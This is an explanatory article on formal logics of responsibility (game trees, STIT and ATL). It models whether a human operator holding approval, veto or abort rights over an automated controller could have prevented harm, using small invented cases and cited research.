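# Modelling approval, veto and abort rights as strategic ability in formal logics of responsibility

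## What the model has to decide: could the operator have prevented the harm?

Formal logics of responsibility are mathematical systems for working out which agents count as responsible for an outcome, given a description of what each of them could do and when. They grew out of philosophical logic and the study of multiagent systems, in which several people or programs act and the result depends on all of them. Human supervision of automated systems is an obvious application. Suppose a program is about to make a payment or delete a batch of files, and a person has some power to stop it. If harm follows anyway, it matters whether that person could have prevented it. To find out, a modeller represents the person's power as moves in a model and calculates what those moves could have achieved.

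The *controller* is the automated agent that proposes or starts an action. The *operator* is the human who holds a right to approve, veto or abort that action.

### Approval, veto and abort

An *approval right* means that the action goes ahead only if the operator says yes. The to-do application Todoist gives its users this right. According to Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation*, an automation pauses before a drastic step, such as deleting 12 completed tasks, and waits for the user to confirm or refuse. If the user never replies, the tasks are not deleted.

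Under a *veto right*, the action goes ahead unless the operator says no. Magazine subscriptions that renew automatically are an example of what the US consumer regulator, the FTC, calls a "negative option", in which the seller treats the customer's silence as acceptance. The British Parliament has both approval and veto rights over secondary legislation. According to the glossary to the *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018*, instruments under the "draft-affirmative" procedure need approval from both Houses before they have any effect, while those under the "negative" procedure take effect automatically unless one House annuls them.

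An *abort right* lets the operator stop an action that has already begun, before it becomes irreversible. Someone uses one when they press the remote a second time to stop a closing garage door before it hits a bicycle. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides for a similar power over high-risk AI systems, through a "stop" button or a comparable procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

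### From an excuse to a formal test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) opens with a list of familiar excuses, such as "I couldn't help it" and "I had no choice". In its running example, Kurt steals John's lunch. Normally we would blame Kurt, but blame no longer seems right if a bully forced him to do it. The entry also extends responsibility to omissions, so an indifferent lifeguard is responsible for not saving a swimmer, and therefore for the death. Operators are mostly in the lifeguard's position, because the controller does the damage and the operator is accused of letting it happen. That accusation has little force if the operator could not have stopped it.

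The general form of the excuse is the *principle of alternative possibilities*: people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Logicians often call it Frankfurt's principle, although Frankfurt (1969) stated it in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* to argue, with counterexamples, that it is false.

"Could have done otherwise" is too vague to calculate with. The usual formal reading is that the agent had a strategy to avoid the harmful outcome no matter what the other agents did. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) finds this reading in a line of papers going back to 2013.

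*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates the ability to prevent harm with an accident that befell Naumov's uncle, who braked at a yellow light and was still slowing down when a lorry ran into the back of his car. In the paper's model, each driver either brakes or continues, and the two vehicles collide whenever the uncle brakes, because the lorry has too much inertia to stop in time. The lorry driver can avoid a collision only if the uncle continues. This meets the loose condition "there is a move of mine and there is a move of yours such that no harm follows" (∃∃), but the formal test for responsibility is "there is a move of mine such that for every move of yours no harm follows" (∃∀). The uncle passes that test because he can guarantee safety by continuing, while the lorry driver fails it because neither of the lorry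 driver's moves guarantees safety.

The philosophical principle contains the words "only if", so it makes having an alternative a necessary condition for responsibility. The formal version departs from the principle again by treating this condition as sufficient too, so an agent is responsible if the outcome happened and the agent could have prevented it. This is quite a strong stipulation, and the kind of responsibility it defines is called *counterfactual responsibility*.

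### Game trees, strategies and win sets

A *game tree* is a branching diagram of who moves when. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, defines it as a finite tree with a single starting point, the root. Each point where the game continues is labelled with the agent who moves there, and the branches leading out of it are that agent's available moves. The end points, where the game is over, are the possible outcomes, and each is labelled with the relevant facts, such as whether harm occurred. An actual course of events is a path from the root to an end point.

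A *strategy* specifies one available move for an agent at every point where that agent would have to choose, including points the game may never reach. It avoids harm from a given point if no path that follows the strategy from there leads to a harmful end point.

In a small tree one can list all the strategies and check them. In a larger one it is quicker to work backwards from the end points. For an agent a and a set X of end points, let win_a(X) be the set of points from which a can force the game to end in X. Shi builds it up by three rules:

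1. Every end point in X belongs to win_a(X).
2. A point where a moves belongs to win_a(X) if *at least one* of its branches leads to a point in win_a(X).
3. A point where someone else moves belongs to win_a(X) if *all* of its branches lead to points in win_a(X).

Nothing else belongs to the set. The contrast between "at least one" and "all" expresses the condition "no matter what the other agents do", because a picks its own moves but has to be ready for any move by the others. The winning strategy follows directly from the set, since a only has to choose a branch that stays inside it at each of its own points.

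Counterfactual responsibility now has an exact definition. Take a statement φ, such as "harm occurred", and an end point w. Agent a is counterfactually responsible for φ at w if

- φ is true at w, and
- the path from the root to w passes through at least one point in win_a(not-φ), where not-φ is the set of end points at which φ is false.

Shi shows that a computer can check this efficiently, in time proportional to the number of points in the tree multiplied by the length of the formula.

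The modeller still has to decide what counts as the harm, and that choice can change who is held responsible. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three factories on the shores of three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two neighbouring lakes, and the fish in a lake die if two factories dump there. Suppose the factories act at the same time and two of them poison Lake B. If "harm" means dead fish in Lake B, each of the two could have avoided it by dumping elsewhere, though that might have killed the fish in another lake. If "harm" means dead fish in any lake, none of the factories had a strategy to avoid it, and none is responsible. Mohsen and Naumov choose the broader definition for this reason. Models of operators need the same care, because refusing an action can also hurt someone. If the harm set leaves out that injury, the model will treat refusal as safe when it isn't.

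### The running case

The following case is an invention, kept as small as possible.

```
START (controller moves)
 ├─ hold ─────> HELD      no harm
 └─ propose ──> REVIEW    (operator moves)
                 ├─ refuse ───> REFUSED   no harm
                 └─ approve ──> HARM
```

It rests on several assumptions:

- The controller and the operator are the only agents, and chance plays no part.
- The operator sees the proposal before answering.
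- Silence counts as refusal, which makes this an approval right. Other defaults and other orders of moves need different trees.
- The controller always obeys a refusal.
- An approved action always goes ahead and always causes harm, while holding and refusing never do.
- The operator knows all this. An operator who cannot tell harmful proposals from harmless ones needs a *uniform* strategy, one that prescribes the same move in both situations.

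Let Safe be the set containing HELD and REFUSED. The calculation of win_operator(Safe) begins with those two end points, by rule 1. Rule 2 adds REVIEW, because it is the operator's own point and one of its branches leads to REFUSED. START belongs to the controller, so rule 3 requires both of its branches to lead to points already in win_operator(Safe). One leads to HELD and the other to REVIEW, so START is added too.

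For the controller, the set starts with the same two end points. REVIEW stays out of the set because someone else chooses there and one of the branches leads to HARM. The controller chooses at START, so the branch to HELD is enough to include it.

| Point | Who moves | Can the operator force a safe ending? | Can the controller force a safe ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | controller | yes | yes |
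| REVIEW | operator | yes | no |
| HELD | nobody | yes | yes |
| REFUSED | nobody | yes | yes |
| HARM | nobody | no | no |

Suppose the controller proposed, the operator approved, and the harm occurred. The path runs from START through REVIEW to HARM. The controller could have forced a safe ending only at START, before it made the proposal, while the operator could have done so at START or at REVIEW, before approving. Both agents are therefore counterfactually responsible for the harm. The test gives a yes or a no for each agent separately, so one agent's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

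A second method gives the same answer. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) write the test as a formula with quantifiers. Let p be true if the controller proposes and q be true if the operator approves, so that harm is "p and q". The controller moves first and is responsible if harm occurred and ∃p ∀q not-(p and q), which holds because setting p to false prevents the harm whatever q is. The operator moves second, with p already true, and is responsible if harm occurred and ∃q not-(p and q), which holds because q could be false. The same formula fits their example of two factories that each dump 10 kg of a pollutant into a river, where 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Either factory could have saved the fish by not dumping, so both are responsible. If the first factory dumps 20 kg instead, the second can no longer prevent the deaths, and only the first is responsible.

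Shi's main example is a real case with the same structure as the running case. In Montana, under the rules in 2014, a board could deny a prisoner's petition for clemency or recommend it, and the governor could grant it only if the board recommended it. If the board recommends the petition and the governor grants it, both are counterfactually responsible for the prisoner's release. If the governor turns down a recommended petition, the governor alone is counterfactually responsible for the prisoner's staying in jail, because the board never had the power to guarantee a release. The definition does not restrict φ to bad outcomes, so in the running case an operator who refuses an action is counterfactually responsible for its not happening. That responsibility would matter if, for example, the action were giving a patient a dose they needed.

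Adding a second operator does not reduce the first one's responsibility either. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) analyse the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles. The President gives the order, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. The keys are 12 feet apart so that nobody can turn both. After a launch, all three people are counterfactually responsible because each could have prevented it alone.

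### Before deployment and after an accident

A designer wants to know whether the operator will be able to stop any harm that threatens, and an investigator wants to know whether the operator could have stopped the harm that happened. In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) treat these as questions of forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility, and distinguish them by whether a group "is able" or "was able" to avoid a situation. They see the forward-looking form as a planning tool, for example to make sure that a system tolerates faults.

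The designer checks the win set at the root of the tree, and the investigator checks it at every point on the path that events took. In the running case both get the same answer about the operator. Their answers can differ if the controller has a third move at START, to act without asking, that leads straight to harm. The operator has no say over that branch, so by rule 3 START drops out of win_operator(Safe), while REVIEW stays in. The designer has to conclude that the operator cannot guarantee safety. The investigator's answer depends on what happened. The operator is counterfactually responsible, as before, if the controller asked and the operator approved, but not if the controller skipped the request.

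Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, proved a general link between the two perspectives for groups of agents, assuming that no agent forgets its own earlier moves. A group can rule out an outcome from the start exactly when, on every path that ends in that outcome, the group had the power to prevent it at some point. A designer therefore cannot guarantee that the operator can rule out a harm if there is even one path to it on which the operator never had the power to prevent it.

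### Ability, blame and liability

The uncle at the yellow light is the only agent in the model who is counterfactually responsible for the collision, but hardly anyone would blame him. He was trying to obey the law, and the collision broke his neck. His counterfactual responsibility means only that he had a move that would certainly have avoided the collision. If an operator who approved a harmful action is counterfactually responsible, that likewise means only that the operator had a move that would certainly have avoided the harm.

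Blame requires more than the ability to prevent the harm. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) adopts three conditions from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees: the agent acts autonomously and intentionally and can tell right from wrong, the agent's action is causally connected to the outcome, and the agent had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Win sets bear on the last condition, but they ignore whether the opportunity was reasonable, since a move counts as an alternative however great the burden on the person who makes it. The paper discusses a self-driving car that has several ways to avoid hitting a pedestrian, one of which is to drive into a roadblock and endanger its own passengers. In a game tree, hitting the roadblock counts as an acceptable way to prevent the pedestrian's death unless the modeller also includes the passengers' injuries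 in the harm set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats knowledge as a separate requirement, under which Kurt is excused if he honestly mistook John's lunch for his own.

The terminology in this literature is not much help. Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, called a group blamable if a statement is true and the group had a strategy to prevent it, which is the same ability test under a more morally loaded name. Baier and colleagues avoid "blameworthiness" because their account leaves out intentions and values. A further complication is that one of the two responsible agents in the running case is a machine. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, the legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

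Courts may not measure ability the same way. Criminal law often judges defendants by what a reasonable person could have done, as the Stanford entry points out, so it can convict someone whose emotional state left them far fewer alternatives. Yazdanpanah and colleagues still think a backward-looking verdict can help justify a finding of liability. Dastani and Yazdanpanah would leave the finding itself to legal procedure and use such formal tools to support the court.

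## Choose a formalism: STIT, alternating-time temporal logic or a game tree

A game tree is one of three common ways to model an operator's power. STIT ("seeing to it that") logic describes how an agent's choice narrows the possible futures. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describes what agents can force in a system that moves from state to state and may never stop. All three give the same result for the running case, but they differ when the controller and the operator act at the same moment, when the process can repeat, or when an investigator wants to know both what the operator chose and what they could have chosen.

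### Moments, histories and choices

STIT comes from the philosophy of action. *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency* (Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, 2006) traces it to a 1988 paper by Belnap and Perloff, who wanted a standard form for sentences about actions. In this form, "Ishmael sailed on board the Pequod" becomes "Ishmael sees to it that Ishmael sailed on board the Pequod".

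A STIT model is a tree of *moments* that branches only towards the future. A *history* is a complete path through the tree, one full course that events could take. In the running case, one history through the moment REVIEW contains the harm and another does not, so the moment alone does not determine whether harm will occur. Logicians therefore evaluate statements at a moment and a history together, written m/h. If φ is true at m on every history through m, then φ is *settled* at m, written □φ. If φ is true at m on at least one of those histories, then φ is possible at m, written ◇φ.

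An agent's choices at a moment partition the histories that pass through that moment into groups, with each history in exactly one group. The agent picks a group, and the other agents, chance and later choices determine which history in it is the actual one. If an agent has nothing to decide, all the histories are in a single group. If two histories still run together after this moment, no agent can choose between them yet.

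The running case has three histories:

- h1: START, HELD
- h2: START, REVIEW, REFUSED
- h3: START, REVIEW, HARM

| Moment | Controller's choices | Operator's choices |
|---|---|---|
| START | {h1} or {h2, h3} | {h1, h2, h3} |
| REVIEW | {h2, h3} | {h2} or {h3} |

At START the controller cannot choose between h2 and h3, because they divide only at REVIEW, where the decision belongs to the operator.

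"Agent i sees to it that φ", written [i]φ, is true at m/h if φ is true on every history in the group that i picks there. This is the *Chellas operator*, named after Brian Chellas. Let C be the controller, O the operator, and "F harm" the statement that harm occurs now or later. At REVIEW on h3, the operator picks {h3} by approving, so [O]F harm is true and the operator sees to it that harm occurs. At START on h3, the controller picks {h2, h3} by proposing the action. Since h2 is harmless, the proposal does not guarantee harm, and [C]F harm is false.

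Chellas STIT awkwardly implies that every agent sees to whatever is settled, so once the harm has happened, even a passer-by sees to it that it has happened. *Deliberative* STIT avoids this by also requiring that φ is not settled (¬□φ). The operator who approves at REVIEW meets that condition too, since refusing was possible.

### A formula for "could have prevented it"

In STIT, the claim that φ happened and agent i could have prevented it becomes

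φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ

Here φ is true on the actual history, and one of i's choices at this moment would have made φ false on every history in the group. The [i] is essential because ◇¬φ alone means only that φ could have been false, perhaps through someone else's choice.

*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) uses this formula to define "causal-passive" responsibility, a single-moment version of counterfactual responsibility. With "F harm" in place of φ, the formula is true on h3 of the controller at START, because {h1} was safe, and of the operator at REVIEW, because {h2} was safe. Both agents are therefore responsible, as in the game tree.

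The formula covers one choice made now, not a plan for several choices. At START the operator's only group contains h3, so the formula is false of the operator there, even though START is in the operator's win set. This causes no problem in the running case, because the operator gets a decisive choice later on the same history.

The formula can give the wrong answer when refusing takes two steps. Suppose, in an invented variant, that the operator has to press "cancel" and then confirm the cancellation, and that harm follows if the operator approves or fails to confirm. An operator who approves straight away had a strategy that guaranteed safety, which was to cancel and then confirm. But no single choice on the first screen guaranteed safety, because the operator could press "cancel" and never confirm, and the actual history never reached the second screen. The formula is therefore false at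 every moment of that history, and a modeller who relied on it would wrongly clear the operator just because cancelling required confirmation. To get the right answer, the modeller needs a modal operator for strategies as well as single choices, which strategic STIT provides.

### Active and passive responsibility

The label "passive" belongs to a distinction between making something happen and letting it happen. Lorini, Longin and Mayor proposed it in *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (2014), which also analyses guilt, pride and moral disapproval. Ramírez Abarca crosses it with three categories from Jan Broersen. Causal responsibility requires only authorship of the outcome, informational responsibility adds knowledge, and motivational responsibility adds intention. With K for "i knows that" and I for "i intends that", the definitions are:

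| Category | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ |
| Informational | K[i]φ ∧ ◇K[i]¬φ | φ ∧ K¬[i]¬φ ∧ ◇K[i]¬φ |
| Motivational | K[i]φ ∧ I[i]φ ∧ ◇K[i]¬φ | φ ∧ K¬[i]¬φ ∧ I¬[i]¬φ ∧ ◇K[i]¬φ |

An operator who approves a harmful proposal without realising it is harmful has only causal responsibility. An operator who knows that approval will cause the harm, and could knowingly have prevented it, has informational responsibility. If the operator also wants the harm, the responsibility is motivational.

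An operator can count as "active" without doing anything physical. Under a veto right, an operator who sits still while a harmful action is certain to go ahead chooses a group of histories that all contain the harm, as does an operator who approves. [O]F harm is true in both cases, so both operators count as active. An omission is merely passive only if the harm still depended on somebody or something else. I see no logical fault in this, but a reader who takes "active" to mean pressing a button will misread the verdict.

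"Passive responsibility" is also used for a weaker test. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) holds everyone else's choices fixed and checks whether the agent could have avoided the outcome. For example, two people walking towards each other can each step left or right, and they bump into each other. Given what the other did, each would have avoided the bump by stepping the other way, so both are responsible under this test. But neither had a step that was safe whatever the other did, so φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ is false of both.

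### Why a veto cannot cancel a guaranteed action

STIT requires agents who choose at the same moment to be *independent*. Take one group of histories from each agent, in any combination, and at least one history must lie in all of them. For the controller and the operator, the corresponding axiom is

◇[C]φ ∧ ◇[O]ψ → ◇([C]φ ∧ [O]ψ)

If the controller can guarantee φ and the operator can guarantee ψ, then they can do both at once.

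The most natural model of a simultaneous veto breaks this rule. Suppose the controller has a choice "execute" that guarantees the action, and at the same moment the operator has a choice "block" that guarantees its absence. Every history in "execute" contains the action and no history in "block" does, so no history belongs to both. The axiom also rules this model out, because if φ is "the action happens" and ψ is "the action does not happen", it requires a history on which the action both happens and does not happen.

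Switching to ATL does not help because, as Broersen and colleagues point out, its axioms imply that two groups with no member in common can never both have the power to ensure contradictory things. The game tree avoids this problem only because a single agent moves at each point.

One way to repair the model is to weaken the controller's choice from executing to *attempting*:

| | Operator allows | Operator blocks |
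|---|---|---|
| **Controller attempts** | action | no action |
| **Controller holds** | no action | no action |

Each of the four combinations now has its own history. Blocking still guarantees that the action does not happen, but attempting no longer guarantees that it does. Suppose the controller attempts, the operator allows, and the action causes harm. Each could have prevented the harm alone, so φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ is true of both. But neither saw to it that harm occurred, because attempting was compatible with a block and allowing was compatible with a hold. Only the two choices together guaranteed the harm. In the running case, the operator answers after the controller proposes, and so does see to it that harm occurs. The change in timing affects whether the operator saw to the harm, but not who is counterfactually responsible for it.

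The other repair is to put the choices at different moments. Independence applies only to choices made at the same moment, so an earlier choice can remove later options. If the operator locks the system first, the controller has no "execute" choice when its turn comes. If the controller proposes first, it cannot guarantee the action, because the operator still has to answer.

The choice of repair should depend on the real system. Separate moments suit a request that waits for an answer, while an attempt suits a stop button that somebody may press at the instant the machine starts. If either the machine's action or the button press might take effect first, the modeller needs two histories for "attempt and block", one with the action and one without. STIT permits this because, as *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) explains, a joint action of all the agents may leave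 more than one outcome open in Horty's version of the logic. Blocking then doesn't guarantee that the action is prevented, so the operator has lost preventive ability at that moment.

According to Broersen and colleagues, Belnap and his co-authors admitted that independence is a fierce constraint but defended it. They argued that if one agent's choice could remove another's options at the same instant, the theory of agency would have to deal with something as exotic as the quantum phenomena of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. For someone modelling an approval system, the axiom is mostly useful for catching errors, because a model that violates it has usually given two parties the final say over the same event.

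### Concurrent game structures and ATL

The computer scientists Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed ATL from 1997 onwards to reason about what groups of agents can achieve in a running system. Its usual models are *concurrent game structures*. Following the definition that Ramírez Abarca (2023) gives in *From ATL to Stit Theory*, with the letters d and o from *Game-Theoretic Semantics for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2016), such a structure consists of:

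- a finite set of states and a finite set of agents;
- an *availability function* d, where d(a,q) is the set of moves open to agent a in state q, which must contain at least one move;
- a *transition function* o, which takes a state and one available move for each agent and gives the next state;
- a *valuation*, which lists the basic facts that hold in each state.

All agents move at once. To model turns, the modeller gives whoever is not on the move a single option, "skip", as *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) does for a game between a runner and a demon. The running case becomes:

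| State q | d(C,q) | d(O,q) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | hold, propose | skip | HELD after "hold", REVIEW after "propose" |
| REVIEW | skip | approve, refuse | HARM after "approve", REFUSED after "refuse" |
| HELD, REFUSED, HARM | skip | skip | the same state again |

The end points repeat for ever because paths in ATL are infinite.

A modeller grants or withdraws a right through the availability function, d. If the operator O cannot refuse in state q, d(O,q) does not contain "refuse". Some definitions have no such function. In Murano, Neider and Zimmermann's *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023), every agent has every action in every state, so a modeller who wants to withdraw a right has to keep the action and give it no effect.

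An ATL formula combines a group of agents A with a statement about time. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ means that A can ensure φ in the next state, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ that A can ensure φ now and always, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φUψ that A can ensure that φ holds until ψ does. "Can ensure" means that the members of A have strategies that guarantee the result whatever the other agents do. A strategy assigns an available move to every finite sequence of states, so it can take the past into account. This definition assumes that agents can tell the states apart, which human operators often can't do.

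The operator's power to keep the system safe is then

⟨⟨O⟩⟩G ¬harm

Many authors write □ for "always" and would write this as ⟨⟨O⟩⟩□¬harm. The letter G avoids confusion with STIT's □, which means "settled".

One of ATL's axioms shows how to calculate where the formula holds:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ

A can keep φ true forever exactly when φ is true now and A can ensure that the next state is one from which it can still keep φ true forever. To find the states from which the operator can always prevent harm, the modeller therefore lists all the harm-free states and removes any from which the operator cannot ensure that the next state is also on the list. The modeller repeats this step until there are no more states to remove.

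In the running case, the list is START, REVIEW, HELD and REFUSED. No entry is removed for the operator, and only REVIEW is removed for the controller, which matches the win sets.

### A process that repeats

The win-set rules work backwards from end points, so they need a process that ends. The striking-out method doesn't. Take another invented variant, with these assumptions:

- After a hold or a refusal, the process returns to START and the controller may propose again.
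- The operator has two refusals. Once they run out, the operator has to approve.
- An approved action always causes harm, and both agents can see the state.

Each state must now record how many refusals remain. REVIEW with no refusals left drops out first, since approval is the only move there. START with no refusals left drops out next, because the controller can propose. REVIEW with one refusal left follows, since refusing leads only to a state that has already dropped out. After six rounds no state is left, so the operator cannot guarantee safety even from the start, because a controller that keeps proposing will eventually get approval.

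The operator's first refusal still prevents harm in the next state, but the operator cannot prevent harm permanently. At REVIEW with two refusals left, ⟨⟨O⟩⟩X¬harm is true and ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G¬harm is false. Suppose the operator approves the first proposal. If the outcome is "harm occurs at some time", the operator is not counterfactually responsible, because the operator had no strategy that would have prevented it. If the outcome is "the first proposal causes harm", the operator is responsible. The modeller therefore has to decide whether the harm has a time limit before asking who could have prevented it.

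With unlimited refusals, ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G¬harm is true in every state except HARM, because the operator can refuse every time. The corresponding game tree would be infinite, while the concurrent game structure needs only the states START, REVIEW and HARM.

### Ability and the choice made

An ATL formula is true or false at a state, whatever happens next. At REVIEW, ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G¬harm is true whether the operator then approves or refuses. In STIT, [O]F harm is true at REVIEW on h3 and false on h2. ATL can therefore express that the operator was able to prevent the harm, but it has no formula for the operator's actual choice. An investigator using ATL has to keep a separate record of the path and check the ability formula at each state along it.

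Strategic STIT, which John Horty introduced, adds long-term plans to the STIT framework. Its formula ◇ₛ[A scstit: φ] means that some strategy available to A guarantees φ. It gives the right answer for the confirmation dialogue, because the strategy "cancel, then confirm" allows only safe histories.

Horty's operator still expresses only that a suitable strategy exists. Broersen and colleagues explain that it is hard to describe the strategy an agent is actually following, because one history can fit several strategies. In the running case, if the controller holds, h1 results whether the operator would have refused or approved a proposal, so the events don't reveal which strategy the operator was following. De Giacomo and colleagues face the same difficulty when they assign responsibility, and they give separate definitions for cases in which the strategy of the agent's environment is known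 and cases in which only the history is known.

Broersen and colleagues also proved that strategic STIT can express everything in ATL. Their translation replaces ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with ◇ₛ[A scstit: …], keeps the temporal operator and puts □ in front of each basic fact. The operator's right becomes

◇ₛ[O scstit: G ¬□harm]

An ATL formula has a model exactly when its translation has a STIT model. The proof assumes that time proceeds in steps and that the choices of all the agents together determine the next moment. The second assumption is easy to satisfy, because a modeller can add "nature" as an extra agent to represent chance. The first matters more when modelling a stop button, because the modeller has to divide continuous time into steps and decide how long each one is.

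Translating a concurrent game structure into STIT can also make the model larger. In the table for the simultaneous veto, three combinations end with no action, and in a concurrent game structure all three can lead to the same state. A STIT model must have a separate history for each, because every history must belong to exactly one choice of each agent. Broersen and colleagues therefore copy shared states, and they show that no ATL formula can distinguish the copied model from the original.

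They doubt that the reverse translation is possible, because a STIT formula can be true on one history and false on another at the same moment. But a modeller doesn't need two separate diagrams, because Boudou and Lorini (2018), in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, interpret STIT directly on concurrent game structures. Their language combines a rich logic of time with statements about what each agent brings about by choosing, so the table of states and moves for the running case can also be used to answer questions about the operator's actual choice.

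Investigators also need to refer to the past, and *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* provides past-tense operators. If P means "at some earlier moment", the single formula harm ∧ P◇[O]G¬harm expresses the question about the running case. It is true at HARM on h3 because the operator could have refused at REVIEW. The formula covers only single choices, so an investigator using it would still clear the operator who faced the confirmation dialogue.

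### Which formalism to use

STIT is the best choice when the question is what an operator actually chose or had a duty to do. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) compares ten readings of the principle that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. Suppose a company requires its operator to prevent harm. On the "ability" reading, the operator has this duty only if one of the operator's available choices guarantees no harm, written ◇[O]¬F harm. The duty can therefore exist at REVIEW but not at START, where the operator has nothing to decide.

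The "control" reading also requires the operator to have a choice that guarantees the harm. An operator with a simultaneous veto has no such choice, because the controller might hold. The reading would therefore free the operator from any duty to block a harmful action, which seems a good reason to reject it for vetoes. Van Berkel and Lyon call it "perhaps too strong".

Software can do some of this reasoning. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, give an algorithm that works out which duties follow from a set of facts and rules, whether a proposed choice complies with them, and whether an agent can fulfil all its duties together. The algorithm returns either a proof or a counterexample, but it covers only choices made at a single moment.

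STIT can also separate what was best from what the agent had reason to do. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) illustrates this with a bet on a hidden coin. A correct bet pays €10, a wrong one pays nothing, and not betting pays €5. The best action is always to bet on the side the coin shows, so objectively the agent ought to bet. Subjectively the agent has no such duty, because they can't tell which bet is right. An operator who must answer a proposal they can't read is in much the same position.

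ATL suits long or repeating processes, such as a monitoring service that raises alerts all day or a controller that can ask again after a refusal. Software can also check ATL formulas efficiently. Engineers who already have a causal model of their system may be able to reuse it. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) shows how to derive a concurrent game structure from such a model, with each transition corresponding to an intervention on the variables the agents control.

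A game tree is the easiest of the three to calculate with by hand and to explain to someone who doesn't read logic. It works well when the process is short, certain to end, and has one agent moving at a time. Many approval rights fit this pattern, since the controller asks, the operator answers, and the process ends. If the process later turns out to repeat, the modeller can reuse most of the work by adding "skip" moves and redirecting the end points, which turns the tree into a concurrent game structure.

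## Encode approval and veto rights: who moves, in what order, and what silence does

The running case treats silence as a refusal, so its operator holds an approval right. This becomes a veto right if the action instead goes ahead when the operator is silent. The change makes no difference to the operator's preventive ability if they can always answer, but it can remove that ability altogether if they sometimes cannot.

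### When approval and veto come to the same thing

So far the operator has had two moves at REVIEW, approve and refuse. With silence written out as a third move, the two rights look like this:

| Operator's move at REVIEW | Under an approval right | Under a veto right |
|---|---|---|
| say yes | HARM | HARM |
| say no | REFUSED | REFUSED |
| do nothing | REFUSED | HARM |

In each column, doing nothing has the same result as one of the other moves. Rule 2 for win sets requires only one good branch at the operator's own points, so a duplicate branch never affects the calculation and the modeller can delete it. Both rights then have the same tree, with one branch to HARM and one to REFUSED. Under either right, the operator can force a safe ending from REVIEW, and therefore from START. If harm occurs, the operator is counterfactually responsible, whether they said yes under an approval right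 or did nothing under a veto right.

This equivalence depends on the operator seeing every proposal and always being able to answer it in time.

### When the operator cannot answer

People fall asleep and messages go astray. A modeller might want to represent this by giving the operator no moves at all, but Naumov and Tao, like the designers of ATL, require every agent to have at least one move at every point. The solution is to count "do nothing" as a move and add a state in which it is the only one. The following extension of the running case is again an invention:

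```
START (controller moves)
 ├─ hold ─────> HELD       no harm
 └─ propose ──> DELIVERY   (chance moves)
                 ├─ arrives ──> REVIEW  (operator: yes, no or nothing)
                 └─ fails ────> AWAY    (operator: nothing)
```

Its assumptions are:

- Chance decides whether the request reaches the operator, and the model attaches no probability to this.
- At REVIEW, the three moves have the results shown in the table above.
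- Silence has the same effect at AWAY as at REVIEW. It stops the action under an approval right and lets it through under a veto right.
- The other assumptions of the running case still hold.

Under the approval right, AWAY ends safely, so a lost message cannot lead to harm. Every point except HARM is in the operator's win set for safety.

Under the veto right, the only branch from AWAY leads to HARM, so AWAY is not in the win set. DELIVERY is also excluded, by rule 3, because chance may take the branch to AWAY, and START is excluded because the controller may propose. If the message fails and harm follows, the path is START, DELIVERY, AWAY, HARM. The operator could not have forced a safe ending from any of these points, so it is not counterfactually responsible, but the controller is, because it could have held instead of proposing.

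To apply this result, an investigator needs a log that records whether the request was available to the operator. An entry of "no reply" could mean that the operator read the request and ignored it, or that the request never arrived. Under a veto right, the operator is responsible in the first case but not in the second.

A designer can restore the operator's preventive ability without switching to an approval right. If the system cancels the action when it cannot deliver the request, and treats silence as consent only after delivery, then AWAY leads to a safe ending and START returns to the operator's win set. This works only if "delivered" means that the operator can see the request and respond, so a message that reaches a sleeping operator's phone still belongs at AWAY.

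The calculation ignores how likely a failure is. Losing one message in a million removes START from the win set, just as losing one in two would. This is appropriate for asking whether the operator can guarantee safety, but it is a poor measure of how safe the system is.

Silence also matters when the action is one that somebody needs, such as a dose of medicine. The modeller then has to ask whether the operator can make the action happen as well as whether they can stop it. From DELIVERY, the answers are:

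| Right | Can the operator ensure that the action does not happen? | Can the operator ensure that it happens? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | yes | no |
| Veto | no | yes |

If messages can be lost, only an approval right lets the operator reliably block the dose, but a lost approval may also block a dose they want the patient to have. With a veto right, they can ensure that the patient gets the dose once the controller has proposed it, but they can't be sure of stopping it, because the veto may be lost. The better default depends on whether an unwanted action or a missed one would do more damage.

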